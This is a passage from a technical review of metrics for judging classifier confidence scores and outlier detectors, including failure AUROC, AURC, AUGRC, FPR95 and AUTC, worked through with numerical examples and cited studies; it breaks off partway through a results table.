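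This metric treats errors, which are usually the smaller group, as the positives. The reverse metric treats correct predictions as the positives and is close to 1 for almost any good classifier. On CIFAR-10, the four methods that Corbière and colleagues compared scored between 0.987 and 0.993 on the reverse metric, but between 0.38 and 0.50 on this one.

Average precision for errors is even more sensitive than AUROC to a change in the classifier. With random confidence scores, it roughly equals the classifier's error rate, whereas failure AUROC stays at 0.5. An untrained network that guesses among ten classes is wrong 90 percent of the time, so it would get about 0.90 with random scores, compared with the 0.50 that ConfidNet got on CIFAR-10. Jaeger and colleagues note that the metric is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier still makes many errors.

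In the example with 1,000 images, average precision for errors rises from 0.20 for the first system to 0.81 for the second, although the second is never better in use. Average precision is similarly misleading across datasets. ConfidNet's average precision was 0.46 for a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.74 on CIFAR-100, even though its failure AUROC was higher on MNIST (0.988 against 0.863). The classifier made far more errors on CIFAR-100, and this alone raises average precision.

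*Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020) warns that these scores are comparable only between models of similar accuracy. The metric can still be used to choose between confidence scores on one frozen classifier, and Corbière and colleagues used it this way to decide when to stop training ConfidNet. Jaeger and colleagues found that it fluctuated a lot between passes through the training data, and got better results by keeping the last version. Their validation set had only 1,000 images, so a classifier with 94 percent accuracy makes about 60 errors on it.

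### Log-likelihood and the Brier score

Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score do respond to the classifier's errors. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Ashukha and colleagues compared many networks and ensembles and found a correlation of more than 0.86 between log-likelihood and accuracy.

These metrics are less suitable for failure detection because they mix ranking with calibration. Suppose two systems each get 90 of 100 two-class images right:

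| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| Confidence when wrong | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.180 | 0.196 |
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |

Both scoring rules give System A a better score than System B, although only B's confidence helps decide which images to refer. System A is perfectly calibrated because it assigns 90 percent confidence to every image and is right 90 percent of the time, but identical confidences are useless for choosing which images to refer. System B is badly overconfident about its errors, but a threshold of 0.995 would reject all ten of them and nothing else.

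This is possible because neither good calibration nor good ranking guarantees the other. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, describe a simple way to get good calibration without good ranking. A developer measures how often the classifier's "malignant" and "benign" predictions are right, say 70 and 80 percent, and assigns every later prediction the figure for its class. The stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, but a doubtful "malignant" gets the same probability as an obvious one. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also found that common calibration methods often reduce the gap in confidence between right and wrong predictions.

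Ashukha and colleagues propose temperature scaling as a partial repair. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant T before the softmax, choosing the T that gives the best log-likelihood on separate data. With two classes, this leaves the ranking unchanged. For system B, the best T is about 2.6, which lowers its negative log-likelihood to 0.25. System A is already calibrated and stays at 0.33, so B now scores better.

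Temperature also changed the ranking of methods in their ImageNet experiments. They tested ensembles with and without test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of each image. Augmentation made the log-likelihood worse before temperature scaling but better afterwards. They conclude that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only at the best temperature for each method. Even then, log-likelihood mostly reflects accuracy, with a correlation above 0.95.

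Log-likelihood does not help evaluate confidence scores that are not class probabilities, such as ConfidNet's. ConfidNet outputs one number between 0 and 1 per image and leaves the classifier's class probabilities unchanged, so the log-likelihood is the same with or without ConfidNet, however well it detects errors.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that researchers should measure the property a use requires, and that referral at a threshold requires only ranking. They tested calibration separately, after fitting a curve to convert scores outside the range from 0 to 1 into probabilities that the prediction was correct. Some uses require both ranking and calibration. For example, a clinic might refer uncertain cases and show patients the probability for the rest. With separate measurements, the clinic could see which of the two to improve.

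### Testing every score on one frozen classifier

One defense of failure AUROC is that it was meant for comparing scores on a single classifier. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a later paper on ConfidNet, defines failure prediction as a task for an already trained model. If every score is applied to the same frozen classifier, the failure labels and the accuracy are the same for all of them, so a higher failure AUROC means better ranking of the same errors.

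This reply holds for ConfidNet's comparison with the softmax baseline, which used the same predictions. In the original experiments, ConfidNet raised failure AUROC from 0.915 to 0.921 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.857 to 0.863 on CIFAR-100. The reply is weaker for the comparison with Monte Carlo dropout, because averaging over dropout runs can change the network's predictions, even though Corbière and colleagues state that all their methods shared one classification network.

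The reply is also useful in practice, because a hospital may have bought or certified a classifier that it is not allowed to change. The hospital can still test different scores on that classifier and choose the one that gives the best ranking.

A team still building its system can also consider dropout, ensembles and new training losses, which a comparison on one frozen classifier leaves out. These methods can prevent errors as well as detect them. Forbidding any change to the predictions would have excluded the dropout classifier that made 200 fewer errors on CIFAR-100.

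Evaluating a failure score on a frozen classifier can also hide the accuracy lost by setting aside data to train the score. ConfidNet learns from examples of right and wrong predictions, but a classifier makes few errors on its own training images. Corbière and colleagues therefore tried setting aside a tenth of the data for ConfidNet. Average precision for errors fell on most datasets, from 0.57 to 0.33 for one MNIST network, partly because the smaller set did not contain more errors than the training set. They note that setting aside more data would leave less for the classifier and reduce its accuracy.

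In their own experiments, Jaeger and colleagues compromised by keeping the network design and training procedure as similar as possible across scores, while letting each method affect the classifier as it naturally would and counting that effect in the result. This keeps dropout and new losses in the comparison, but it requires a metric that takes accuracy into account.

### Reporting accuracy beside AUROC

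Another response is to keep failure AUROC and report the classifier's accuracy next to it. In the example with 1,000 images, a reader would then see that the second system has a higher AUROC but lower accuracy, 90 percent compared with 95 percent for the first.

When two systems have the same accuracy, comparing them by failure AUROC works better than the objection by Ashukha and colleagues suggests. Traub and colleagues show that AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC, so at equal accuracy the system with the higher failure AUROC lets fewer errors through on average over all rejection levels, even if the two systems make different errors. A higher failure AUROC does not show that the confidence score itself is better, since the method may have replaced errors that are hard to detect with easier ones. This distinction matters to researchers who want to know why a method works, but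 not to users who only want the better system.

When two classifiers differ in accuracy, the reader has to decide how to weigh accuracy against AUROC. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report accuracy, AUC and calibration error for many training methods. In most of their comparisons, accuracy and AUC improve together. But when they combined their method with a calibration loss called AdaFocal on CIFAR-100, using a small vision transformer, accuracy rose from 52.4 to 53.1 percent while AUC fell from 96.6 to 93.9 percent. A reader can't tell from the table alone which system is safer. It is also unclear whether these AUC values are failure AUROCs. The paper's formula compares right and wrong predictions, but its description of the metrics refers to separation between the classes. Many of its CIFAR-100 values are also around 98 percent, far above the 89 percent that ConfidNet reached in tests by Jaeger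 and colleagues.

Two systems with the same accuracy and failure AUROC can accept different numbers of errors at the same rejection level. A hypothetical third system matches the second, with 90 percent accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.975. Its lowest-ranked images are, from the bottom up, 22 right predictions, 50 wrong ones, one right one, and the other 50 wrong ones. Rejecting the lowest 5 percent removes 28 errors and leaves 72 among the accepted images, compared with 50 for the second system. Ashukha and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the share of rejected images, which would show this difference.

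## Averaging the error rate over all rejection levels

The risk-coverage curve is the plot that Ashukha and colleagues recommend, with the error rate in place of accuracy and coverage in place of the rejected share. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) drew one in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* for a CIFAR-100 classifier, with the softmax baseline as its confidence score. On 10,000 images, the error rate was about 29 percent at full coverage and about 6 percent on the more confident half.

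Two such curves can cross, which makes it hard to rank many methods. Geifman and colleagues therefore summarised each curve by the area under it, AURC. Jaeger and colleagues later recommended AURC as the primary metric for all four fields because it depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking of its predictions. Traub and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that recommendation, then argued that AURC combines accuracy and ranking badly and proposed AUGRC as a replacement.

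### How much each error counts

Sort N test images from most to least confident, and let R_k be the error rate among the top k. AURC is the average of these error rates:

AURC = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_N) / N.

A wrong prediction at rank r is among the top k for every k from r to N, and each time it adds 1/k to R_k. Its total contribution to AURC is therefore

w(r) = (1/N) × (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/N),

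and AURC is the sum of w(r) over the ranks of all the errors. With ten images, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 and an error at rank 10 adds 0.010.

The weights of all N ranks sum to 1, so AURC is an error rate in which some errors count more than others. With random scores, it equals the ordinary error rate on average. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the weights for an unlimited supply of images. An error counts −ln(u) times as much as in the ordinary error rate, where u is the share of all images with at least as much confidence as the misclassified one. This factor is 4.6 when u is 1 percent and 0.69 when u is 50 percent. The most confident tenth of the images carries a third of the total weight, and the least confident half carries 15 percent.

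Three rankings of ten images show the effect:

| Ranking | Ranks of the errors, most confident first | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 |
| B | 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 |
| C | 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 |

For A, the error rates among the top one, two, three and so on are 1, 1/2, 1/3, down to 1/9, and then 2/10. Their average, the AURC, is 0.303, and nearly all of it comes from the single error at the top. B has the same accuracy and failure AUROC as A, but half the AURC. C has lower accuracy and a lower failure AUROC than A, but a better AURC.

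Whether A or C is more useful depends on how many images the system accepts. If it accepts three or fewer, C lets no errors through and A lets one through. If it accepts four, both let one through, and if it accepts five or more, A lets fewer through. AURC favours C because A has such high error rates at the lowest coverage levels (100, 50 and 33 percent).

### Subtracting the best possible value

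A classifier that makes errors cannot have an AURC of zero, because at full coverage the system accepts all of them. The best ranking puts every error below every right prediction. If the error rate is e, selective risk is then zero up to a coverage of 1 − e. Beyond that point, accepting a further share x of the images adds only errors, so the selective risk is x / (1 − e + x). The area is

∫₀ᵉ x / (1 − e + x) dx = e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

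For the CIFAR-100 classifier, Geifman and colleagues calculated 0.04800 with this formula and 0.04802 with the exact sum over the images. The formula is less accurate for very small test sets. With two errors in ten images, it gives 0.021, while the exact sum is 0.031.

Excess AURC is the AURC minus this best possible value:

excess AURC = AURC − e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e).

The appendix of Jaeger and colleagues gives the excess AURC as AURC − accuracy × log(accuracy), which appears to be a misprint. This formula omits the error rate e, so a perfect ranking would score e instead of 0.

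Geifman and colleagues introduced the subtraction so that researchers could compare confidence scores across different problems. Excess AURC still depends on accuracy, although Jaeger and colleagues described it as essentially a pure ranking metric. If half of a classifier's errors have the lowest scores of all and the other half are scattered at random among the correct predictions, failure AUROC is 0.75 whatever the error rate, but excess AURC rises from 0.025 at an error rate of 5 percent to 0.136 at 30 percent.

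Normalised AURC, a proposal by Cattelan and Silva, also takes random scores into account. It divides the excess AURC by the excess that random scores would have:

normalised AURC = (AURC − best AURC) / (e − best AURC).

A perfect ranking scores 0 and random scores give 1 on average. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which concerns the identification of molecules from mass spectra, reports a relative AURC and uses random rejection as a baseline. Normalising removes most of the dependence on accuracy in the example above, where the value is 0.51 at an error rate of 5 percent and 0.54 at 30 percent. It does not change how AURC weights the errors, as the three rankings show:

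| Ranking | Best possible AURC | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.031 | 0.272 | 1.61 |
| B | 0.031 | 0.118 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.065 | 0.194 | 0.82 |

On failure AUROC, A and B are equal to random and C is worse than random. On normalised AURC, A is much worse than random, while B and C are better than random. C beats A on every version of AURC.

### Counting accepted errors among all images

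Traub and colleagues trace the problem to averaging selective risk. A patient with an accepted prediction would want to know the selective risk, but a developer comparing whole systems would want to know how likely the next image is to end in a silent failure. Traub and colleagues define the generalized risk to measure this. It is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all images, including rejected ones, so it equals selective risk times coverage. For the skin-lesion ensemble at 80 percent coverage, the selective risk is 2.5 percent and the generalized risk is 2.0 percent.

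AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalized risk against coverage. With images ranked from most to least confident, an error at rank r adds 1/N to the generalized risk at each of the N − r + 1 coverage levels that include it, so it adds (N − r + 1)/N² to the average over all levels. (The paper's appendix has −1 where this sum gives +1.) The weight falls linearly with rank. On 10,000 images, an error at the top rank counts twice as much as one in the middle, whereas in AURC it counts 14 times as much.

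The trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines, replaces the +1 with +1/2. A's two errors then contribute 0.095 and 0.005, and B's contribute 0.055 and 0.045, so both have an AUGRC of 0.100, while C has 0.165. This order agrees with accuracy and failure AUROC.

AUGRC has an exact relationship to those two quantities. Draw one image at random and use its confidence as the threshold, which makes every coverage level equally likely. Then draw a second image. AUGRC is the probability that the second prediction is wrong and the system accepts it. This can happen in two ways:

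- Both predictions are wrong, which has probability (1 − acc)², and the second has the higher score, which happens half the time.
- The image that sets the threshold is right and the second is wrong, which has probability acc × (1 − acc), and the wrong one has the higher score, which has probability 1 − AUROC_f.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2.

Traub and colleagues describe AUGRC as the probability that, of two random images, either both are failures or only one is, and it has the higher score. The probability of that event is actually twice AUGRC, because the two images can be drawn in either order. For ranking A, the probability is 0.2 and AUGRC is 0.1.

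The skin-lesion ensemble had an accuracy of 92.6 percent and a failure AUROC of 0.889, which gives an AUGRC of 0.0103. Averaged over all coverage levels, about 1 percent of lesions would be silent failures. Random scores on the same classifier would give an AUGRC of 0.037. A perfect ranking would give 0.0027, which is the second term of the formula alone. Subtracting that term from the AUGRC and dividing by acc × (1 − acc) recovers 1 − AUROC_f. This cleanly separates ranking from accuracy, which excess AURC does not do.

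AUGRC falls whenever accuracy or failure AUROC rises and the other stays the same. Its formula also determines how strongly each affects AUGRC relative to the other. At an accuracy of 95 percent and a failure AUROC of 0.90, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers AUGRC about as much as raising failure AUROC by 0.03. This ratio follows from weighting every coverage level equally.

On a frozen classifier, AUGRC therefore ranks confidence scores in the same order as failure AUROC does. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of selective prediction for rare diseases, confirmed the formula on its own results to within 0.00001. For this reason, it does not treat AUGRC as an independent check on its comparisons.

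### Five requirements and a benchmark

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a metric that summarises all thresholds:

| Requirement | Examples of metrics that fail it, according to Traub and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Respond to both accuracy and ranking | Failure AUROC |
| Improve whenever one of these improves and the other stays the same | AURC, excess AURC, failure AUROC, negative log-likelihood, Brier score |
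| Judge a ranking by how many swaps separate it from the best one | AURC, excess AURC |
| Work with any confidence score | Negative log-likelihood, Brier score |
| Allow other measures of error than right or wrong | Failure AUROC, negative log-likelihood, Brier score |

The last requirement matters when classes are very unequal in size, or when the task is to label every pixel of an image, where a prediction can be partly right. AUGRC meets it because the generalized risk can use any error value instead of 0 or 1, although the formula with failure AUROC then no longer applies.

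They also reject an earlier metric, F1-AUC, because it can get worse as accuracy improves. F1-AUC, where higher is better, is 0.71 for a classifier with 56 percent accuracy and a perfect ranking, but 0.61 for a classifier that makes no errors.

The case against AURC rests on the second and third requirements, and both depend on how one measures ranking quality. AURC improves whenever someone corrects an error without changing the order, or moves an error down the ranking. It breaks the second requirement only if failure AUROC measures ranking quality, as in the comparison of A and C. No series of such corrections and moves leads from C to A, because one error would have to move up to rank 1. Someone who cares mostly about very low coverage could accept how AURC orders A and C.

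To test whether the choice of metric matters in practice, Traub and colleagues reused the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, with 13 confidence scores on six datasets. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set, sampling with replacement and keeping the original size. In each sample they ranked the confidence scores under each metric, then averaged the ranks across samples. AURC and AUGRC gave different top threes on five of the six datasets. The rankings under each metric were stable in statistical tests on the bootstrap samples, so the differences are unlikely to be due to which images happened to be in the test sets.

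The practical size of the difference is less clear. For this comparison, Traub and colleagues chose some training settings, such as whether to use dropout, separately for each metric. They also published rankings on the original test sets that use the same settings for both metrics. In these rankings, the same three scores rank highest under both metrics on four of the six datasets, the exceptions being CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. On SVHN, the four best scores have AUGRCs between 0.00338 and 0.00341, so their order hardly matters to a user.

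In one case on CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues compared the entropy score from Monte Carlo dropout with a score from Deep Gamblers, a method that trains a network to abstain when it is unsure. The Deep Gamblers system had higher accuracy and a higher failure AUROC, but a worse AURC. Four of its 446 errors, all within the most confident 27 percent of the images, caused high peaks at the start of its risk-coverage curve. Both systems' confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

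A single label can have a large effect on AURC. On the 9,000 test images in this benchmark, an error at rank 1 adds 0.0011 to AURC, about a fifth of the 0.0052 that Jaeger and colleagues measured for the top averaged probability from Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10. The error adds only 0.0001 to AUGRC, about 2 percent of the 0.0046 for the same confidence score.

The case is a clear illustration, but it is not typical of these two methods. Over five training runs by Jaeger and colleagues, Deep Gamblers again had higher accuracy (95.0 percent against 94.5) but slightly lower failure AUROC (0.934 against 0.937).

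### The case for extra weight on confident errors

Bad labels are a reason to clean the test set as well as to change the metric. If the labels are right, confident errors are the ones a failure detector most needs to prevent, because a system that accepts a useful share of its inputs will accept them too.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained language models with a reward based on AURC. They think it makes sense that AURC gives confident predictions more weight, because these tend to stay accepted as the threshold rises. That reason also supports AUGRC, which gives confident errors more weight by counting an error once for every coverage level at which the system accepts it. AURC weights them even more heavily because it also divides by the number of accepted predictions at each level. Preferring AURC to AUGRC therefore requires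 a reason to care about the error rate among accepted predictions even when there are very few of them.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, evaluated 16 confidence functions for detectors of malicious Android apps over 30 months. They considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC as a main metric because they wanted to emphasise confident errors, which never trigger a referral. They also said that AUGRC gives less weight to the low coverage levels their framework targets. They acknowledged that excess AURC still depends on the error rate, so they interpreted it alongside F1.

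The choice made little difference to their ranking, because excess AURC and AUGRC had a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 means the same order. Their stated interest in low coverage also fits poorly with their simulated deployment. They aimed to refer 400 apps a month to analysts, on average 11.7 percent of arrivals, so they would accept nearly nine apps in ten.

Low coverage matters more to a laboratory that wants to clear only its safest cases automatically. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared a single network with an ensemble of two on 917 images of cervical cells. Accuracy was 96.6 percent for the single network and 97.3 percent for the ensemble, which was not a statistically significant difference. The ensemble halved the average AURC, from 0.0045 to 0.0022, and had the lower value in all five test folds.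 With all the folds combined, the single network made its first error once coverage passed 18.3 percent, while the ensemble made none up to 72.8 percent.

AURC showed a difference here that accuracy largely missed and that such a laboratory would care about. However, Albzour and Lam warn that AURC weights a missed abnormality the same as any other error, and the ensemble missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single network.

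Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that AURC puts extremely large weights on the most confident examples, even though their order usually means little. A prediction with a softmax score of 0.9999 may not be safer than one with 0.9998, but AURC can change noticeably depending on which of the two is wrong. For training, they propose a loss that gives every example above a chosen confidence the same weight.

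These arguments depend on which coverage levels a system will use. AURC and AUGRC both average over all of them, including levels at which a clinic would refer nearly every patient. If a team can rule out part of the range, it can average over the rest, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this. A team that will use a single fixed operating point doesn't need an average.

### Tied scores and the ends of the curve

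Two programs can compute different AURCs from the same predictions. One reason is tied scores, which are common because softmax probabilities often round to exactly 1. Suppose the five most confident of ten predictions are right, and the other five all have the same score and include two errors. If a program ranks the tied predictions in file order, AURC can range from 0.031 to 0.112, depending on where the errors fall.

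Jaeger and colleagues found this flaw in the code by Geifman and colleagues. Their own version treats tied images as a single step, since no threshold can separate them, and draws a straight line across the step, which gives 0.050 in the example. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on risk-controlled image classification, uses the expected error rate under a random order of the tied images, which gives 0.071. Herzog and colleagues use an equivalent method. The straight line gives a lower value partly because the expected error rate rises quickly at the start of the tied group and then levels off. AUGRC avoids the discrepancy because the expected number of accepted errors rises in a straight line.

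Herzog and colleagues also prevent some ties by calculating uncertainty from the difference between a network's raw outputs, when these are available. This preserves an order that rounded probabilities would lose.

The low end of the curve causes a second problem, because at zero coverage the error rate is zero divided by zero. Jaeger and colleagues report that in the code by Corbière and colleagues, the risk dropped to zero after the last step, which favoured methods with many ties at the top. They describe a correction that carries the last error rate back to zero coverage. Albzour and Lam instead start the curve at a coverage of 1/N and divide the area by the width of the remaining range. On ten images, the choice can reverse a comparison:

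| Method of calculating AURC | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the error rates among the top k | 0.303 | 0.259 |
| Trapezoid rule, first error rate carried back to zero coverage | 0.343 | 0.244 |
| Trapezoid rule from coverage 1/N, divided by the width | 0.270 | 0.271 |

With 10,000 images and no ties, these methods differ by at most about 0.0001. That is small compared with typical values of 0.005 on CIFAR-10, but it can exceed the gap between two closely matched methods.

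Stopping the curve early has a larger effect. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reproduced an earlier study of language models and found what looks like an example. The earlier study reported the same AURC, 0.311, for a yes-or-no flag and a count on 300 problems. Both signals ranked the same 221 answers first, but the count also ordered the remaining 79, so the areas under the full curves would normally differ. They would be equal if the calculation stopped after those 221 answers, at 73.7 percent coverage. The paper could not confirm this because the earlier study's value for a perfect ranking did not fit a shortened curve. It therefore calculated the area both ways, and its own conclusion held in both cases, though by a smaller margin on the shortened curve.

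### Estimating AURC from a small test set

Even a correct program only estimates the AURC that a system would have on an unlimited supply of images. In their 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues showed that the usual average over the top k is a sound estimate. Each weight w(r) is the average of the ideal weight, −ln(u), over all the positions that the image at rank r might hold in the full population. The estimate is generally biased, but its error shrinks at least as fast as √(ln N / N), up to a constant. By this bound, ten times as many images reduce the error by a factor of about 2.7.

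AURC's weights are least certain at the top of the ranking, where they are largest. An error on the top-ranked of 10,000 images has a weight of 9.8 relative to an ordinary error, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 around the ideal value. A larger test set does not reduce this uncertainty for the top image, although it makes each image a smaller share of the total.

Zhou and colleagues tested the estimates by dividing test sets of photographs and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples. The usual estimate approached the AURC of the whole test set as the batches grew. SELE, a simpler score that others had proposed as a lower bound on AURC, stayed too low at every batch size, and doubling it usually gave a value that was too high. The AURC of the whole test set is also an estimate from a finite sample, so the experiments show that the usual estimate from small samples agrees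 with the one from larger samples, but not how close either is to the true value.

With small datasets, researchers often use cross-validation, which trains a separate model for each fold and tests it on images it has not seen. They can then average the AURCs of the folds or pool all the predictions and calculate a single AURC. The results can differ because pooling ranks predictions from different models against one another, and a confidence of 0.95 may not mean the same in each. Albzour and Lam measured an average AURC of 0.0045 and a pooled AURC of 0.0072 for the single network, compared with 0.0022 and 0.0020 for the ensemble. The ensemble's AURC is therefore about 52 percent lower when averaged and 72 percent lower when pooled. Albzour and Lam base their statistical conclusions on the separate folds.

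## Thresholds, base rates and costs

AUROC, AURC and AUGRC summarise results across all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one, which its operators have to choose before they see the images it will face. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that a high AUROC suggests that a good threshold exists, but does not ensure that it is easy to find.

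### What an area hides

Detectors with the same AUROC can suit different users. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated several outlier detectors to show this. Two of them had these results:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier AUROC | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Familiar images flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers | 60.8% | 46.3% |
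| Outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of familiar images | 46.5% | 80.1% |

Detectors A and B have the same AUROC, but their ROC curves cross. Detector B is better for a user who must catch nearly every outlier, and detector A is better for one who can reject only a few familiar images.

AUROC also includes thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose a factory must flag no more than 5 percent of familiar images. With outliers as the positive class, the usable part of the ROC curve covers a twentieth of the horizontal axis and contributes at most 0.05 to the AUROC. Raising the share of outliers caught from 40 to 80 percent throughout this part would add only 0.02.

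### Two metrics called FPR95

FPR95 is meant to avoid this problem by using a single point on the curve. A researcher treats one group as positive, sets the threshold so that the detector correctly labels 95 percent of the positives, and reports the share of negatives that it labels as positive. Lower is better, and random scores give about 95 percent.

FPR95 depends on which group is treated as positive, and papers from 2026 disagree. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), which introduces a test set of outlier photographs, and *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, treat familiar images as positive. Their FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted at the threshold that keeps 95 percent of familiar images. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), on anomalies in reinforcement learning, and *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026), on graphs, treat outliers as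 positive. Their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged at the threshold that catches 95 percent of outliers.

Within image classification, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found the same conflict between OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, and the paper that introduced the ViM detector. They also noted that some papers never specify which group is positive. This choice reverses the ranking of the two simulated detectors. A has the better FPR95 when familiar images are positive (46.5 against 80.1 percent), and B does when outliers are positive (46.3 against 60.8 percent).

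The same quantity can also have different names. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) treats outliers as positive and reports the true positive rate at a 5 percent false positive rate. This is the share of outliers caught when the detector keeps 95 percent of familiar images, which equals 100 percent minus the FPR95 in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*.

A developer who wants to keep 95 percent of familiar images can set the threshold using familiar images alone, but catching 95 percent of outliers requires a sample of them. *OOD-RL-Bench* sets its threshold from the scores of the anomalies it tests on, which a deployed system could not do for an anomaly that nobody had anticipated.

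Keeping 95 percent of familiar images is an arbitrary target. One of the tasks in *ICONIC-444* concerns almonds, where this target would mean discarding one good item in twenty. The paper therefore argues for also reporting FPR99, the false positive rate when 99 percent are kept. Even when set to keep only 95 percent, a detector called GRAM accepted 93.4 percent of rye flakes and 31.6 percent of one category of glass shards.

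FPR95 is also an estimate from a finite sample. If the true rate is p and the test contains n outliers, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is one half. For the 655 outliers in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the standard deviation is at most 1.95 percentage points. The paper checked this by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each larger dataset in its comparison, and found standard deviations between 1.4 and 1.8 points. The calculation holds the threshold fixed, so it leaves out the error from estimating the threshold on a limited number of familiar images.

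### When outliers are rare

Suppose a detector keeps 95 percent of familiar images and wrongly accepts 20 percent of outliers. The number of outliers among 100,000 images determines what its flags are worth:

| | 1,000 outliers | 50,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images flagged | 4,950 | 2,500 |
| Outliers flagged | 800 | 40,000 |
| All flags | 5,750 | 42,500 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13.9% | 94.1% |
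| Outliers accepted | 200 | 10,000 |
| Outliers as a share of accepted images | 0.2% | 17.4% |

A detector's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. AUROC and FPR95 are the same in both columns because they depend only on rates within each group, not on group size. Test sets often contain about as many outliers as familiar images, so they can make a detector's flags look far more reliable than they would be in use.

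If a detector flags 80 percent of outliers and 5 percent of familiar images, a flag multiplies the odds that an image is an outlier by 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. When outliers are 1 percent of the images, the odds rise from 1:99 to 16:99, a probability of 13.9 percent. For half the flags to be right, the ratio of the two rates would have to be 99, so a detector that still caught 80 percent of outliers could flag only 0.8 percent of familiar images.

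The detector can still be useful despite its low precision. With 1,000 outliers, it catches 800 and raises 4,950 false alarms, or about six for each outlier caught. That ratio may be acceptable if the outliers are glass shards in food, but too high if each alarm stops a production line.

### AUTC and the scale of the scores

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose another metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which rewards a wide gap between the scores of familiar images and outliers. They argue that a wide gap leaves more room for choosing a threshold. AUTC needs scores between 0 and 1, with higher scores for stranger images, and takes four steps:

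1. At every threshold t from 0 to 1, find the share of familiar images that score at least t. These are false alarms.
2. At every t, find the share of outliers that score below t. These are misses.
3. Plot both shares against t and measure the area under each curve.
4. Average the two areas.

Perfect separation at the ends of the scale gives 0, and random scores give 0.5.

The areas have a simple meaning. A familiar image with a score of 0.3 is a false alarm at every threshold up to 0.3, so it adds 0.3 to the first area before averaging over images. The first area is therefore the average score of familiar images. By the same reasoning, the second is 1 minus the average score of outliers, so

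AUTC = (1 − (average outlier score − average familiar score)) / 2.

AUTC thus depends only on the difference between two averages. Unlike AUROC, it changes when someone rescales the scores, even if their order stays the same:

| Scores | Familiar images | Outliers | AUROC | AUTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.8 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First detector, scores halved | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.3, 0.4 | 1 | 0.375 |
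| First detector, scores pushed apart | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.96, 0.98 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Second detector | 0, 0, 0.7 | 0.6, 1 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

The first three rows show the same detector with its scores on different scales. The scale doesn't affect which decisions the detector can make, but its AUTC varies by a factor of 15. The second detector ranks one familiar image above an outlier, yet its AUTC is better than the first detector's AUTC on its original scale.

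Some scores cannot cover the whole range from 0 to 1. For a two-class classifier, 1 minus the softmax baseline never exceeds 0.5, so its AUTC cannot fall below 0.25, however well the score detects outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to transformations of the score, that it weights false alarms and misses equally, and that it can penalise a score equal to the true probability of being an outlier.

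A wide gap in raw scores is not necessarily a safety margin. Halving the scores halves both the gap and any shift in the scores from one dataset to the next. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether better separation makes detection more reliable in use.

Their experiment with two real detectors gives some evidence. Both used networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was ODIN, and the other was SNGP, a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer. The paper tried two thresholds for each. The first accepted 95 percent of familiar images. The second made false alarms and misses equally common when CIFAR-100 served as practice outliers, and flagged 19.6 percent of familiar images for ODIN and 16.2 percent for SNGP. The last column is the difference between the two shares of missed outliers:

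| Detector and outliers | AUROC | AUTC | Missed, first threshold | Missed, second threshold | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, Tiny ImageNet | 99.11% | 33.6% | 4.3% | 0.5% | 3.8 |
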